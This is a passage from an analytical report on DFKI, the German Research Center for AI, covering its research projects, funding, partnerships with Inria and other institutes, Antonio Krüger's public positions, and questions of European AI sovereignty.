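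ActGPT is a good example of what DFKI meant by neuro-symbolic AI in 2022 and also fits the Twinned AI of 2025. DFKI has described ActGPT's design but has not given success rates, so it is too early to say how well the system works.

In industry, the ESCADE project aims to make AI models up to 90% more energy-efficient. One of its methods is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" only what it needs for a particular task. The researchers have shrunk models by up to 90% this way, according to DFKI's *KI als Transformator*. They also compressed an image model that the steel group Stahl-Holding-Saar uses to sort scrap. The compressed model needed less energy and worked better in some respects. The 90% reduction achieved so far is in size, and the energy saving has to be measured separately because, as other DFKI researchers warned in 2026, smaller models are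 not automatically more efficient than larger ones.

In health, DFKI and its spin-off intelligentX have built knowledge graphs with hundreds of millions of links between genes, proteins, drugs and diseases. AI systems search these graphs for unknown connections, and researchers can trace the links behind a result. DFKI also worked on µSAM, which adapts a general image model to microscope pictures. A biologist clicks on a cell, the model draws its outline, and the biologist corrects any mistakes. Andreas Dengel's department is preparing a spin-off that will use this experience to analyse cell cultures.

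In farming, the Yield Consortium predicts harvests months in advance. It combines satellite images, which arrive every five days, with data on weather, soil, terrain and past crops. DFKI's partners are BASF Digital Farming, the reinsurer Munich Re and John Deere, whose parent company owned a share in DFKI in 2021. DFKI reports an accuracy of more than 90% for wheat in the United States. Predicting the average yield can also come close in a normal year, so judging how much the AI adds would require a comparison with that simple forecast.

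### The share of the new themes

DFKI had 29 research departments in August 2026, and in November 2025 Krüger spoke of more than 400 projects. No breakdown by theme is public, so any estimate of each theme's weight has to rely on indirect evidence.

DFKI announced the three innovation fields in March 2025 in an article tagged with six departments, about a fifth of the total. At the trade fair that month it showed nine exhibits, three for each field. Quality control in car-body construction counted as Twinned AI, and optical quality control for smaller companies counted as Sustainable AI. Both are the kind of industrial project DFKI was already doing, which suggests that it partly used the fields to sort existing work.

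The Lobbyregister entry for 2025 gives a rough idea of how much specialised funders gave. The environment ministry, which runs the Green-AI Hub for smaller companies, gave €2.8 million, about 4% of the listed public grants. The agriculture ministry gave €0.9 million. The health ministry and the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what public health insurance covers, together gave only about €0.4 million. These are minimum figures for the three subjects, since the research ministry and the EU also fund projects in them.

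Generative AI has become more visible in DFKI's magazine. Of the six projects and subjects featured in November 2025, only ESCADE dealt mainly with generative models. In August 2026, at least five of the seven articles on research results involved language models or other large pre-trained models. In most of these five, the large model was one part of a system for a specific job, such as outlining cells or planning a robot's movements. DFKI chooses what to feature, so the change may be greater in the magazine than in the laboratories.

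## DFKI's place in German and European AI

The German government funds a network of six AI competence centres as part of the national AI strategy it adopted in 2018. Five belong to universities: BIFOLD in Berlin, the Lamarr Institute in Bonn and Dortmund, MCML in Munich, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, and the Tübingen AI Center. DFKI is the sixth, and the only one that is a company with industrial shareholders.

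DFKI calls the network "the central core of the German AI research ecosystem". The German and French research ministries (BMFTR and MESR) similarly name DFKI and the other competence centres as the key actors on the German side in their 2025 joint plan, *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures*. The German ministry funds all six centres, so its opinion is better evidence of DFKI's political standing than of its scientific quality.

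### The competence centres

The five university centres have had institutional funding since 1 July 2022. The federal government gives them a combined total of up to €50 million a year, and their home states also contribute. DFKI gets up to €11 million a year in project funding from the federal research ministry, according to DFKI's *German and French AI Competence Centres Strengthen European AI Sovereignty* (2025). This is the federal half of the plan in the declaration the ministry signed with seven states in October 2021.

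An average university centre can receive €10 million a year in federal money, slightly less than DFKI's €11 million. The university centres' money is safer because it is permanent, while DFKI's funding plan covers only seven years. A government that needed to save money could also approve fewer DFKI projects. But DFKI depends less on this funding, which equals only about 12% of its total output in 2025.

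DFKI has locations in exactly seven states, so Berlin was presumably one of the signatories, but the Lobbyregister lists no grant from Berlin. Either the other six states are covering its share or Berlin supports DFKI in a way not listed in the register.

Krüger led the network's scientific committee for one year, in 2025. The role gave him a platform but no obvious control over the other centres' research or money. His main task was to organise the annual All Hands Meeting, where up to 300 researchers from the six centres present their work. The 2025 meeting took place in Saarbrücken in early November, and French AI centres attended for the first time. In his opening speech, Krüger said Germany should use the network to carry out the AI parts of the High-Tech Agenda, the federal government's technology programme, according to DFKI's *All Hands Meeting of AI Competence Centers* (2025).

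### The partnership with Inria

DFKI's closest foreign partner is Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, which has coordinated France's AI strategy since 2018. The two signed a memorandum of understanding on 22 January 2020, less than three months after Krüger's appointment. Krüger probably inherited much of the agreement, because the institutes had already worked together for decades, at first in Saarbrücken and Nancy, and DFKI (2020) reported that their managers had met regularly during 2019.

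The memorandum set up a joint steering committee to choose projects. The subjects it covered included AI for factories, cybersecurity, wearable devices and cooperation between people and robots. The French and German research ministries held joint calls for proposals in 2020 and 2022 and funded 29 projects with about €25 million, an average of less than €0.9 million each. DFKI and Inria probably received only part of this, because the ministries were supporting Franco-German AI research in general.

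DFKI lists nine projects in its overview of the cooperation. They include:

- **MePheSTO**, which looks for measurable signs of psychiatric disorders in recordings of conversations and in brain and heart activity.
- **NEARBY**, which is developing a brain-computer interface that works all day with simple dry electrodes. Most current devices use gel and need a long calibration for each user.
- **FAIRe**, which designs AI for small devices with little memory and computing power.
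- **R4Agri**, which studies how farm robots can follow technical and legal rules when they work alone for long periods.

The projects show that the 2020 agreement led to actual research. Its success is harder to judge because DFKI mostly describes the projects' aims and gives neither budgets nor results.

The partners later added teaching and support for new companies. In May 2024 they agreed to develop start-ups together with the company Triathlon, according to DFKI's *Deepening the French-German Technology Partnership* (2024). Their fifth joint summer school took place near Paris in October 2025. One of its two tracks was on "Twin AI", which largely overlaps with DFKI's Twinned AI, according to DFKI's *Join IDESSAI 2025* (2025).

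### The French-German Center on AI

On 18 June 2026, DFKI and Inria signed an agreement to create a joint French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. Both countries' research ministers attended the signing at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes the plan most fully.

The main part of the centre is a "Project Factory", which will develop joint research projects into prototypes and software. Companies from both countries will get direct access to the projects, with manufacturing, health and mobility as the main sectors. Other universities and research organisations can join. DFKI has not explained how the partners will select projects or who will own the results.

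A think tank will study the social effects of AI, help the public understand the technology and advise politicians and businesses on regulation, ethics and standards. The centre will also help researchers move between the two countries. It will initially use offices at DFKI's and Inria's existing locations rather than a large new building. DFKI and Inria planned to set up these offices from July 2026 and to launch the first programmes in "late 2026". Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026) also reported that they would build up the centre by the end of the year.

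DFKI gave no budget when it announced the centre, and no figure has emerged since. It is also unclear whether any programme had started by early December 2026, when the partners still had a few weeks to meet their timetable.

The missing budget matters because DFKI describes the centre as a permanent institution. Without its own money, the centre could become little more than a new name for projects the ministries would have funded anyway. Krüger said the partners were "moving beyond mere declarations of intent". He had made the same point about the memorandum in January 2020, saying it showed that "we are not only talking about the French-German AI cooperation".

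According to a press summary published by Saarland University (2026), the centre is meant to make Europe more independent of the big technology companies and to help Saarland. The head of the Saarland state chancellery attended the signing.

Besides DFKI, Inria has another important German partner in Fraunhofer. In their 2025 plan, the BMFTR and MESR assigned Fraunhofer and Inria to facilitate an industry-led Franco-German AI roadmap. A report on industrial AI followed in April 2026, and its proposals will feed into a planned European programme of large industrial projects, according to the science news service idw. Fraunhofer's role is notable because DFKI considers transfer to industry one of its own strengths.

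France and Germany also cooperate on AI safety through other organisations. In July 2026 the two governments agreed that France's INESIA and Germany's newly founded AI safety institute, DE-AISI, would work together, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. The new centre's think tank may cover some of the same questions.

### Agreements with Canada, Luxembourg and Brazil

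DFKI signed or announced several other international agreements in 2026. Most are statements of what the partners would like to do.

The partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, is the least clear. DFKI reports that the two announced it at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, without giving terms or a budget. It fits into a wider agreement between the German and Canadian governments. They launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance earlier in the year to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

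At the conference, the governments announced money for a different organisation, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Fortin (2026) reported in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu'à 300 M$ sur l'IA de Yoshua Bengio* that Canada and Germany will give it up to $300 million. If they split the full sum equally, Germany's share would be larger than the €77 million the federal research ministry has planned for DFKI over seven years.

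DFKI signed a memorandum in February 2026 with the Luxembourg AI Factory, a centre that gives companies and researchers access to computing power. DFKI would help develop algorithms and monitor the training of models, and in return could use the MeluXina supercomputer. The partners still had to negotiate a detailed contract, according to Luxembourg Trade and Invest's *Luxembourg AI Factory and DFKI boost EU AI ambitions* (2026). DFKI has a separate data-sharing agreement with Luxembourg's national data service.

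In April 2026 DFKI signed two memoranda with Brazilian organisations at the Hannover Messe trade fair. One partner, the industrial research centre SENAI CIMATEC, has long worked with DFKI's robotics researchers. In 2013 its parent organisation opened a robotics institute modelled on DFKI, with Frank Kirchner of the Bremen site as scientific director, and the cooperation produced FlatFish, an underwater vehicle that inspects offshore energy equipment. The other partner, the NEXUS AI Campus in Joinville, is new. DFKI (2026) mentioned no funding for either agreement, but the FlatFish work makes the SENAI CIMATEC agreement more likely to produce results.

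### Krüger's public positions

Krüger argues that Europe can still become independent in AI if its countries work together. At the meeting in Saarbrücken in November 2025, he described AI as increasingly "a central operating system for the economy and society" and said the challenge was to design it so that people could "rely on it as we do on electronic calculators". That is a demanding standard because a language model, unlike a calculator, can give different and wrong answers to the same question. The standard also explains why he keeps returning to neuro-symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

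Krüger supports AI regulation with reservations. He told the journalist Corinna Visser that the EU's AI Act could make Europe a global pioneer but still had room for improvement, and that regulation must not stifle innovation. In January 2025 he said Germany and Europe should invest more in safety technology and promote innovation rather than try to contain the risks through regulation alone. DFKI would benefit from such investment, though that does not make his argument wrong.

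He made these remarks when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out. The British government started this review of the evidence in 2023, and Bengio chaired it. Krüger was one of 96 experts and the German government's appointee, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). DFKI also lists him as a contributor to the 2026 edition. DFKI does not specify which parts he worked on, and with so many experts, the report's conclusions cannot be treated as his.

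Krüger saw faulty AI systems as the greatest danger. If AI became part of everyday life without working as people intended, it could gradually influence society. The report also discussed criminal misuse and, as a controversial point, the possibility that humans could lose control of AI. Krüger's emphasis on reliability is closer to DFKI's research than either of these risks.

He was also a member of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020 and examined the technology's social, economic and ecological effects. His DFKI biography lists the membership but not the positions he took. He chairs the international advisory committee of NICT, Japan's national institute for communications technology, and the scientific advisory board of OFFIS, a computer science institute in Oldenburg.

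Krüger presents DFKI's many locations as an advantage for technology transfer. DFKI belongs to Southwest X, a consortium that supports start-ups in Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate. According to idw, he said DFKI could also help young companies at its locations in four other states. On his website, he writes that the key to responsible AI that can transform industry "lies in research".

### Independent judgements

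No outside assessment of DFKI as an institution appears to be public, apart from the official accounts of the 2022 evaluation. But outside researchers have assessed the policy that DFKI is part of.

On 19 October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with NVIDIA to bring more of the company's AI chips to Germany. The partnership reportedly involves Siemens and Deutsche Telekom and an investment of at least €100 million. *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) presents expert opinions on the partnership, collected for journalists by the Science Media Center.

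Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, considered the partnership useful but warned against confusing it with technological sovereignty. He thought hundreds of millions of euros would not be enough. He advised Europe to put less effort into ever larger language models and more into efficient models, robotics and industrial AI, where German companies have valuable data and experience.

Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at LMU Munich, called the partnership a necessary bridge. In his view, Europe needs American chips for now but should control how it runs and uses them while it builds alternatives. He pointed out that leading language models cost far more to develop than models for other kinds of data, and are also expensive to run and keep secure.

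These opinions support much of DFKI's work. Its main subjects include robotics and factory automation, which it has worked on for decades, and energy-efficient models. But neither researcher was assessing DFKI, and choosing good subjects does not guarantee good results.

Glauner also disagrees with some of DFKI's priorities. He puts more weight on capital, entrepreneurship and simpler rules than on computing power, which he does not see as Europe's main problem. At the November 2025 meeting, Ferri Abolhassan, then chairman of DFKI's supervisory board, had opened a discussion on "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. DFKI called these centres essential. If Glauner is right, Europe would still have too few companies able to turn additional computing power and research into products.

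### American ties and the claim of sovereignty

DFKI says its work strengthens Europe's digital sovereignty, yet five of its shareholders in 2021 were American groups. Under German company law, the shares DFKI holds in itself carry no votes, so these groups had five of 33 votes, or about 15%. Changing a German limited company's articles normally takes three quarters of the votes cast, so the five could not have blocked such a change even by voting together.

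American donations are also small. Intel gave about €0.33 million in 2025, or 0.35% of DFKI's total output that year. The public grants listed in the same Lobbyregister entry were more than 200 times as large. American shareholders may still learn about research early or meet good researchers, but there is no sign that they control what DFKI studies.

DFKI's dependence on American technology is a bigger problem for the claim. NVIDIA leads the market for chips used to train AI models, and many Chinese developers use its products as well. Some DFKI researchers also build on American models, as in the database project that used Claude or GPT. Most European research institutes depend on American technology in the same ways.

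The leading AI models come from the United States and China, as the Science Media Center noted in October 2026. Soofi's €20 million grant is at most a fifth of the NVIDIA investment that Glauner considered too small. German companies are also looking for partners abroad. Aleph Alpha, which worked with DFKI on OpenGPT-X, signed a merger agreement with the Canadian company Cohere in September 2026. The two companies hope to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the merger still needs regulators' approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026).

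DFKI can contribute to European sovereignty in AI in a limited sense, though this falls far short of Europe leading the field. Glauner and Ommer both value being able to adapt a model, run it on one's own computers and keep control of the data. Open models such as Soofi S make this possible even if they are weaker than the best American ones. A German manufacturer could use one to analyse confidential designs without sending them to a foreign company.

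DFKI does not seem to have responded publicly to the objection about its American shareholders. It came closest to answering the wider doubts in the panel on gigafactories, whose members agreed that Europe "must and can develop AI innovations independently". Krüger said at the same meeting that Europe had the computing infrastructure it needed "with the AI Gigafactories". Three months later, Luxembourg Trade and Invest still described the gigafactories as future projects. If market shares stay as they are, most of the gigafactories' chips would come from NVIDIA.
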